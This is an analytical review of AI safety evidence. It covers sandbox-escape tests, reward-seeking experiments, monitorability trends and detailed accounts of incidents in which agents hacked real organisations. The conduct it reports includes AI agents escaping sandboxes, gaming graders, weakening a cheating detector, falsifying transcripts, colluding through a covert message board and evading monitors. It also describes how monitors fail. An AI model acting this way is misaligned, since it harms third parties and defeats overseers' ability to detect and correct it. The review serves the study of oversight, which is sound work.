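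A small weakness shared by every monitor can let through more dangerous actions than all their other weaknesses combined. Suppose three monitors each miss 1% of an agent's dangerous actions. If their misses are independent, one dangerous action in a million gets past all three. But if one in 1,000 is a kind that none of them can recognise, at least one in 1,000 gets through. Each monitor would still miss about 1% when tested alone, so separate tests wouldn't reveal the problem. If the developer instead tried 3,000 representative dangerous actions against all three monitors at once, it would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that got through.

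Once the developer knows about the shared weakness, improving the three monitors in other respects would hardly reduce the risk. Adding a fourth monitor that caught half of the actions the others can't recognise would roughly halve it.

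## Do lessons from weaker models hold for stronger ones?

A developer that releases models and repairs their faults needs those repairs to carry over to later models. If old fixes still work in a new model and old tests still find its faults, each generation starts from a safer position. Otherwise, the developer has to start again with every model, including the first one that could do irreparable harm.

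Boaz Barak and lc expect lessons to carry over from one model to the next, so failure rates should fall over time, or at least change slowly enough for developers to keep up. Yudkowsky predicts that this pattern will break once a model could defeat its developers. His argument is compatible with years of falling failure rates before then, so good results on today's models can't refute it. Bad results would be more informative, because if methods often failed when a model became only slightly more capable, it would be hard to believe that they would survive a much bigger change.

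### Sandbox escapes in successive Claude models

Anthropic tests whether its models stay inside deliberately weakened sandboxes. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

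*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic gives a model a routine task in a flawed sandbox, where something outside the sandbox would help it finish. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, adds that the method uses 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. Some prompts stress urgency or tell the model to search for what it needs, but none gives it permission to leave the sandbox. A second, stronger sandbox surrounds the flawed one, so the model can't harm real systems.

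Siren records whether a model reaches outside the sandbox, whether it uses what it finds there, and whether it does so without a reasonable claim to have permission. The 39% figure seems to be the rate on the second measure. On the strictest measure, the rate was 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models.

This drop is good evidence for the optimists. A few months after Mythos 5, the more capable Mythos 5.2 had a misuse rate more than ten times lower. A drop that large across 1,700 scenarios can't be due to chance, although the difference between 3.3% and 3.1% easily could be.

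The improvement is weaker evidence that the next model will behave as well. The newer models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, though they mostly didn't misuse what they found. Anthropic isn't sure why they improved. It thinks training examples and practice tasks about respecting boundaries may have helped, but there may be other causes. A developer that doesn't know why a failure became rarer can't easily predict whether it will stay rare.

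Starting a trend at Mythos 5 also makes later improvement look larger, because Mythos 5 behaved worse than an earlier model's results would have suggested. Anthropic had judged that earlier model, Mythos Preview, to be its best-aligned release so far, although it was also much more capable than its predecessors and worked more autonomously. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network while it had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

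XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they recognised the tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 says Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating in August because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

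So the record goes from good to bad to good again in less than a year. A comparison that starts with the worst model will usually show an improvement, because the next model is likely to be less extreme whatever the developer does. The tests may also be harder for some models than for others. Anthropic warns that the scenarios in some of its audits contain details tailored to the models its researchers were working on at the time. Another model may misbehave less often only because the researchers haven't found the version of the scenario that would cause it to misbehave.

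### Accidents and wrong aims

How well repairs carry over from weaker models to stronger ones may depend on how the stronger ones fail. A model that consistently pursues the wrong aim may resist correction, while one that fails at random won't resist but may fail differently each time.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which of these becomes more common. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

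error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. Incoherence here means variance's share of the total error. It is 0 if the model picks the same wrong option every time, and close to 1 if its answers scatter around the right one.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. When the researchers compared long and short answers to the same question, the long ones were about as accurate but more incoherent, so the pattern isn't only due to harder questions taking longer.

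Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their errors on easy questions were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the results were noisy. In a toy experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards a goal. As the networks grew, they learned the right goal faster than they learned to keep moving towards it.

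Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This would suit developers who fix failures as they find them, because a model that fails at random isn't hiding its failures from tests. Developers can also reduce variance by averaging several answers. If bias² and variance each contribute 0.10 to a model's error, averaging ten independent answers cuts the variance to 0.01 and the total error from 0.20 to 0.11. Averaging rarely works for actions, such as deleting a database, because an agent can't take the same action several times and average the results.

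The measure can be misleading for rare disasters. Suppose an agent behaves well with probability q, and score good behaviour as 1 and bad behaviour as 0. The agent's average squared error is then 1 − q. Of this, bias² is (1 − q)² and variance is q(1 − q). Dividing the variance by the error gives

incoherence = q

High incoherence means that a failure varies between runs, but the model may still be pursuing a goal within a single run. For example, an agent that sabotaged its successor in one of every 1,000 identical runs would be 99.9% incoherent, even if it planned each act of sabotage carefully.

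Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks with clear right answers, and they don't think training rewarded the wrong thing to any meaningful extent. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they worry that the badly specified goal will come to cause most of the error, because more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds.

### Models that learn to please the grader

Training often rewards slightly the wrong thing because the automatic graders that score a model's work are imperfect. A model may then learn to do whatever it believes the grader will reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. In ordinary tests, a reward-seeker looks the same as a model that tries to do what its developers intended, because the grader usually rewards the intended behavior.

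In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to test whether a model is reward-seeking, meaning that it acts to please its grader. They generated thousands of fictional memos, news articles and other documents in which the grader preferred one style of code while users or OpenAI's leadership preferred another. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents that swapped the preferences. If each copy tends to follow the preference its documents gave the grader, the model is reward-seeking. To check the method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method gave the right answer in all four tests for the grader-pleasing and leadership-pleasing models, but in only one for the user-pleasing model.

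Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI then examined four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then choose between keeping its promise and finishing a coding task. The early snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task, rather than honesty, roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early snapshot and multiplied them by 68 in the late one.

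If developers catch a reward-seeking model lying and train it to be honest, it may learn only that this grader checks for honesty. The repair would then hold where the model expects a check but might fail elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training generalised worse when the model was more aware of its graders. More varied training examples may not help, because a competent reward-seeker does well on those too.

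Across 14 coding tests, o3 sided more with the grader as training went on, while its preferences between other authorities changed little. But on two of the four main tests, the rise was small and uncertain. The o3 snapshots also lacked the safety training that a released model gets. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after similar training, and found no effect. This kind of training can apparently produce reward-seeking, but doesn't always do so.

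Models that have learned reward hacking are more sensitive to what the grader seems to prefer. Højmark and colleagues measured how far a model's coding style shifted towards the grader's supposed preference. The average shift was 33 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose less, from 2 points to 15.

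Anthropic's 2025 research suggests that reward hacking can also lead to much broader misalignment. When researchers asked a model that had learned to cheat to build a detector for cheating, it deliberately made the detector weaker. The detector was only 65% as effective as intended, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. Safety training only partly corrected the model. Højmark and colleagues mention another partial remedy, which is to tell a model during training that it may exploit the grader, so that what developers ask for matches what they reward. The experiment suggests that a fault in one kind of work can spread to another, including safety research, but it doesn't show how often this happens in the training of released models.

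### Forecasting the effects of training

If developers could predict how training will change a model, they wouldn't have to rely as much on lessons from weaker models that happen to hold for stronger ones. Several groups published early attempts at such predictions in late 2026.

Developers usually train a model on example answers before they apply reinforcement learning. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a model's behaviour after the first stage predicts its later behaviour, but that particular behaviours can become far more or less common during reinforcement learning. Predictions improved when the researchers considered both how common a behaviour was at the start and how much better it scored than the alternatives. They compared predicted gains with actual gains across 318 training runs.

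In their formula, each batch of training changes the logarithm of a behaviour's weight by

learning constant × share of answers that show the behaviour × its average advantage

where the advantage is how far the behaviour scores above the average answer. Because the share is part of the formula, rare behaviours spread slowly at first. Suppose a behaviour starts in 0.1% of answers, has one alternative and always scores better than it by the same margin. On its way to half of all answers, it spends about 90% of the time below 1% and then takes off. A developer who sampled 500 answers at the start would have a 61% chance of missing it completely. Steady pressure can therefore produce what looks like a sudden change, though a developer who found the behaviour early and measured its advantage could see the change coming.

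*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use to separate the effect of selection on a trait from other changes. Under this equation, a trait can spread without being useful if it tends to accompany something that earns reward. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on school maths problems and tracked features of its internal activity. A feature's initial correlation with correct answers predicted whether it would strengthen or weaken, but not by how much.

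Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model in which reward-seeking can start out very unlikely and still prevail if training is varied enough.

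If this is right, developers face a trade-off. They vary training partly so that good behaviour will carry over to new situations, but variety may also favour a strategy that only imitates good behaviour. These studies examine changes during the training of a single model. Forecasting how the next generation of models will behave is harder, because their data and graders will differ too.

### Fixes that carry over and findings that expire

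The most direct way to test whether a fix carries over is to try the same fix on several models. Anthropic did this with Siren. Anthropic told each model what kind of sandbox it was in and what it could access, and instructed it to stop and report if it lacked permission. This reduced attempts to reach outside the sandbox by 68% to 96%, depending on the model. When Anthropic added a tool for reporting flaws and an automatic check on each action, misuse fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the five other models.

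The same safeguards therefore worked on the worst-behaved model and on more capable ones that came later. Developers can rely on this kind of fix more easily than on a change to a model's aims, because they can reapply it to each new model and measure the result. But 杨 relays Anthropic's caution that the test results aren't estimates of the risk in real use.

Other lessons have become outdated within days. An AI researcher writing as peralice reported that models often keep cheating even when it's obvious that they are in a test. Four days later, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, a public version of Mythos, and it didn't fit this pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1, but from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2. peralice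 calls the result very tentative because the work took only a couple of days.

Failures can carry over too. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created AISI's hacking exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets weren't real people. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but other companies' models gave similar results.

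Greater capability doesn't seem to automatically make models resistant to deliberate attack. Carlsmith points out that developers have struggled to make models withstand jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around their training), even though the models can behave well, people can recognise the failures, and the tests put nobody in serious danger. Anthropic reported no critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1, but it relies partly on classifiers separate from the model. Because the new model was better at hacking, Anthropic gave those classifiers a wider safety margin, so they also block some harmless requests.

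### When a model could succeed

All this evidence comes from models that improved at the kinds of tasks earlier models could already attempt. Developers can often measure such improvements. For example, graders estimated that experts would need 15 working days to reproduce the biology work that teams did with Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Even so, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that testing successive models would give advance warning of a sudden leap, though he thinks it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 has made one.

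A model that could take power would have an option that no earlier model had. Developers have to use tests in which misbehaviour is survivable to infer whether the model would take power, a problem that Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes".

More testing may not help. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that a model is behaving well only because it can't yet win, and a 95% chance that it is trustworthy. Either way, it will pass every test in which it can't win, so after passing ten million such tests, you should still think there is a 5% chance that it is waiting. UK AISI faced this problem when it tested three earlier Claude models. It found no sabotage of research, but warned that sophisticated models might sabotage research only when confident of success, and that its method might not catch this.

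Optimists can reply that a waiting model would sometimes slip, because it would have to judge correctly every time whether it could win. If it misjudged one test in 1,000, then 3,000 clean tests would reduce the 5% to about 0.3%. Christiano relies on something similar when he expects slightly weaker systems to reveal slightly weaker versions of a dangerous ability. Current models misjudge their situation, as Mythos 5 did when it treated real people as simulated, but models will probably make fewer such mistakes as they improve. If the model slipped only once in a million tests, 3,000 clean tests would leave the 5% almost unchanged.

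Hägele and colleagues found that models are most incoherent over long sequences of actions, which is another reason for hope, since a takeover would probably take many steps. However, agents need to notice and correct their own errors to do any long job well, so developers are likely to keep improving this ability, which a takeover would also require.

Carlsmith thinks people can sometimes make this kind of inference safely. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had one. Developers can study an AI far more thoroughly than anyone can study a friend. They can run it on an enormous range of inputs, change one detail at a time, and see how changes in training affect its behaviour. The model needs to behave safely only in the dangerous situations it will actually encounter, not in every imaginable one. And a flaw in training that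 makes a model cheat on its tasks won't necessarily make it seek power.

Carlsmith proposes that developers first get a model to follow instructions wherever mistakes are survivable, then make sure it isn't faking. The model could still behave unexpectedly when it moves to dangerous situations, but it wouldn't be trying to hide this, and developers could study similar changes in safe settings. For instance, they might observe what a model does when it first gets access to a valuable system, with other safeguards in place.

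He considers these steps very difficult and says the available ways to prevent faking could easily fail. Safe tests also become scarcer as models improve. Even a long conversation may be dangerous if the model is persuasive enough to manipulate its testers. Developers can't create some situations, such as a world in which someone really has cured cancer, so they can't see how a model would behave in them.

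If a model that could take over declines to do so, that will be meaningful evidence that the alignment methods work, and the model can help align its successors. But developers can get this evidence only by risking a takeover.

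## Are failures still noticed, reversible and repaired in time?

Unless they take that risk, developers have to learn from smaller failures, which they can do only while those failures are fixable. In 2026, AI models attacked real organisations during tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI. All three have published accounts of what went wrong, so we can check whether people noticed the failures, could undo or absorb the damage, and repaired the causes in time.

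### What monitors can still see

A model that monitors an agent may read its actions, its chain of thought or both, and can block an action or alert a person. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, call a system monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable. Since May they have used AISI's tests of unreleased models to track the properties that monitorability depends on. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

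Models are easier to monitor when they have to write out their reasoning to solve a hard problem. AISI therefore measured how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The more a model can work out silently, the less a monitor can learn from what it writes, although planning an attack is different from solving a maths problem.

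AISI also told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models were better at this than earlier ones, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use, without such instructions.

In another experiment, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alert in 45% of attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor still caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated steps. AISI used a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off.

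The 45% leaves out the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Counting those runs, it escaped unseen about 16% of the time. An earlier model that never refused and succeeded 15% of the time would have done almost as much damage. Mythos 5.2's refusals may therefore have offset much of its greater skill, but this is reassuring only if it would also refuse in real use. In September, *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) had already suggested that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

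### When a model suspects a test

Tests before release can also reveal failures. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one such test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may not have believed this or acted on it, but when it behaves well, its developer can't easily tell whether it would have behaved as well had it not considered the possibility.

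In the worst case, this makes good behaviour very weak evidence. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real, and never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If it never suspected a test, 1,000 tests would produce about 50 failures. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, only 40 of the 1,000 tests can reveal a problem, and it has a 13% chance of passing them all. A developer who saw 1,000 clean tests would normally conclude that the failure rate was below 0.3%. With 40 informative tests, the developer could conclude only that it was below about 7%.

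A model can also behave worse when it suspects that a situation is simulated. Mythos 5 attacked real people while reasoning that they were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model says it thinks the situation is simulated. This makes sense because a model that gives invalid reasons in a test for believing that people are simulated may give the same reasons when the people are real.

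Anthropic tries to measure how much this awareness affects a model's choices. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the investigator could connect the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures are consistent with AISI's 96%, because a model can consider that it may be in a test without changing what it does.

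cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. If a model behaved the same way whether or not it suspected a test, it wouldn't matter how often it did so. Researchers can check this by giving a model the same task with and without a clue that it is a test, as peralice did with Fable 5.2. However, this comparison needs a version of the task that the model takes to be real. If the model already suspects a test in nearly every case, adding a clue may change little, and the researchers could wrongly conclude that suspicion has no effect.

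### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident began with a small failure two months before the attack. On 12 May, an agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed, so it asked other agents for it by leaving a note in a service that OpenAI used to supply them with software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board, according to OpenAI's technical report. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet without permission.

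OpenAI's staff saw signs of this several times. In late May, an internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were using the board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The agents then overloaded the service, which went down on 4 July. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They closed the known routes and rebuilt the service, which wiped the board, and evaluations resumed on 7 July.

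OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders handling the outage didn't know about the board or how significant the agents' communication was. So some people at the company had noticed the failure, but not the people who needed to act on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings.

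The agents built a new board on 8 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Tens of thousands of agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant them to work separately, but about 1,200 of them used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

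The agents mainly wanted to cheat on the evaluation. Perhaps 30–40% of ExploitGym tasks are impossible by mistake. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out the secret code that a successful attack would reveal. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a code obtained in the wrong way, so they broke into Hugging Face to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how a code was obtained, so the agents could have cheated successfully days earlier without attacking anyone.

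The agents also practised falsifying their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked actions or results, all of them small and obvious tests. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people, but more ambitious falsification could also mislead a person or monitor relying on the transcripts.

Some agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. Others had doubts but gave in. One agent paused because it thought the attack unauthorised, then continued after another agent wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline.

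The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data into a public dataset. Hugging Face could replace the credentials, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of the data, so the damage is better described as absorbed than reversed.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced a security incident three days later. OpenAI, still unaware that its own agents were responsible, asked Hugging Face on 17 July whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert about activity inside OpenAI's systems, where agents had taken over a research cluster, led staff to investigate. The next day, they linked the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's agents. The cluster takeover was separate from that attack, so OpenAI was partly lucky to discover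 the link when it did. But Hugging Face's investigation had already found the name of an OpenAI server, so the two companies would probably have discovered the link eventually.

OpenAI's normal safeguards did little to limit the harm because many weren't running. OpenAI had left its chain-of-thought monitors off for these evaluations. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In later tests, adding the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses cut the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold in some cases.

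These results suggest that OpenAI could have prevented the attack with tools it mostly already had. But OpenAI had improved its monitors using lessons from the attack, so they may be worse at catching other kinds of failure. The monitors also depend on written reasoning, which AISI expects to become less informative.

Chance also played a part. Many agents, including all the main coordinators the investigators identified, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why. The agents' limited ability mattered less than the fact that they were only trying to get a better score. They often got in each other's way, but they were still capable enough to break into two companies.

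### Four incidents at Anthropic

Nine days after OpenAI announced its involvement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had also broken into real systems. Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 old transcripts. The search missed some relevant transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

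Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is good evidence that few similar cases were missed, although Anthropic had to rely on Claude's judgement of other Claude models.

In all four incidents, Claude was doing a hacking exercise built by the same outside partner. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a setup mistake left it connected. Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September.

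Anthropic is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The owners could remove the package and change their credentials, but couldn't take back what the model had already seen. Anyone could have installed the package, so the number of affected systems stayed at 15 largely by luck.

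Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The company could restore the records only if it had copies, and could never be certain of undoing the leak. The harm was limited because the model was looking for the answer to the exercise and had no other use for the data. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

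An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts, then stopped on its own after identifying them as real. This was probably lucky too, since the model carried on in most of Anthropic's reruns.

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, found that it couldn't, and then broke into outside systems. A working way to abort might have prevented this. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others, but doesn't think it was more severe.

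None of the models tried to hide evidence or work with other agents. Each run included 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had time to step in. Anthropic has since added live monitors and found that they reliably catch this kind of behaviour.

Anthropic initially misjudged the cause. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Clearer evidence during the attack didn't meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If Anthropic had kept its first explanation, it might have fixed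 the internet connection but not the misalignment.

The bias can also mislead monitors. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity classifiers on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's own argument that everything was simulated. A monitor that reads only actions can't be misled this way, but AISI's results show that models are getting better at evading such monitors.

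UK AISI caught one failure in its own evaluations late and another early. The one caught late was Mythos 5's attacks on real people in July, which AISI (2026) considers serious although they caused no real-world harm. In the other case, a model mistakenly given an impossible task ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. AISI reports that this set off a security alert and did no damage. It also warns that its monitor for cheating may miss some attempts, so its counts are minimums.

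### How long detection and repair took

| Failure | Time before the developer or tester recognised it | Time to repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o, 2025 | About three days | About two days |
| OpenAI agents' message board | About ten weeks before OpenAI understood its significance | Five days to stop all use of the main model; other repairs were still under way in late August |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Nine days | The same repairs |
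| Early Opus 4.6 break-in | About seven months | Anthropic had already moved on to newer models |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | Less than a month | About two months before AISI resumed most tests |

These delays matter more when models improve quickly. If a measure of ability doubles every D months, a delay of d months multiplies it by

2^(d/D)

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that leading agents can finish grows by about 6% in nine days and 55% in ten weeks, and almost quadruples in seven months. The ability to finish longer tasks doesn't translate directly into greater harm, but a developer that takes seven months to discover a failure may by then be running much more capable models with the same fault.

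OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. The share doubled in about the time it took Anthropic to find the January incident. Staff chose which tasks to hand over, so the figures could also reflect changes in what people delegate. But researchers are certainly using agents heavily, with the median researcher at OpenAI using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Agents are doing more work in the kind of internal research environment where the Hugging Face attack began.

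Better agents can speed up oversight too. Wijk and colleagues used agents to read more than 1,000 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long. They estimate this took about $400,000 worth of AI use, and say a similar investigation would have been impossible in six days without the agents. But the agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

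METR estimates that fully investigating why a model misbehaved could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports. Anthropic's agreement with METR allows eight weeks for the four Claude incidents, and the two organizations can extend it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) says that AISI needed about two months to restrict internet access, add live monitoring and reconsider how it designs its tests, and that this was only the first phase.

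Developers can contain a failure much faster than they can explain it. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If a monitor had raised an alert a day before the Hugging Face breach, this rule would have left plenty of time to pause the activity. The rule also removes some of the discretion that let the evaluation continue on 27 June. But it applies only after a person or monitor raises an alert.

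### Two readings of the incidents

An optimist can point out that these failures were discovered while they were still survivable, as Christiano predicted. The agents discussed their plans openly on the board and in their written reasoning. The victims absorbed the damage, and the incidents led to improvements. OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations. Anthropic found its own incidents by searching its records, and it added tests for the behaviour it discovered.

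A pessimist can reply that oversight was already too slow. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with AI's capabilities, and that people can't contain a loss of control they can't see. OpenAI's repair in early July fixed the service but didn't change the agents' behaviour, and the agents got around the repair within about a day of evaluations resuming. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this major warning shot "might be the last one we get".

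The optimists have the better case on repair. Once the companies understood what had happened, they found several safeguards that would have stopped most of it. The evidence on detection favours the pessimists, especially because failures that nobody finds are never counted. OpenAI's agents crashed a service and left tens of thousands of messages, yet the company took weeks to understand what they were doing. The Claude models worked alone and left less to notice, and Anthropic discovered what they had done only when it went looking.

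Future models may also leave fewer traces. OpenAI's agents had already begun learning to falsify their records, and they had unauthorised internet access, on and off, from late May until 20 July. Agents pursuing a more harmful goal than a better score could have had the same access over those eight weeks.

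## Which signals should end the tolerance of fixable failures

When OpenAI's on-call staff found agents using a message board in June 2026, they had to judge on the spot how serious it was, and they let the evaluation continue. People can make such decisions in advance by agreeing on trigger signals, which are observations that will require stronger demands. Once a signal appears, a developer can no longer rely on fixing failures afterwards and has to either show beforehand that the system is safe or hold it back.

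*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, relied on tests for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed them, its developer would pause certain work and notify other developers, who would pause related work too. They would all resume once they had met agreed safety thresholds. But a model's failures can also stop being fixable, and so become intolerable, without the model getting more capable, for example because people can no longer do without it.

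### From a risk limit to a trigger

Aviation and nuclear power companies translate their limits on risk into measurable terms. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025), by a team mostly from SaferAI, explains how AI developers could do the same. The process starts with a risk tolerance, the level of risk that society is willing to accept. Developers then choose key risk indicators, which are proxy measurements of the risk, such as a model's score on hacking tasks, and key control indicators, which measure how well the safeguards work. They set thresholds for the two in pairs, so that if a risk indicator reaches its threshold, the matching control indicator must reach its own.

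Any two of the three quantities determine the third. Imagine a developer that accepts at most a one-in-1,000 chance per year of unnoticed sabotage, and expects its agents to attempt sabotage once in ten years. Its checks can then miss at most 1% of attempts. If more capable agents would make one attempt a year, the checks can miss only 0.1%. A developer whose checks can't do better than 1% has to stay with the weaker agents. (These figures are invented.)

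Campos and colleagues want developers to halt development if they can't reach the required level of control. They warn that without a stated tolerance, risk can keep rising while safeguards become less adequate. They also want developers to track indicators outside the model, such as how much criminals use language models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer scored 0% for such indicators.

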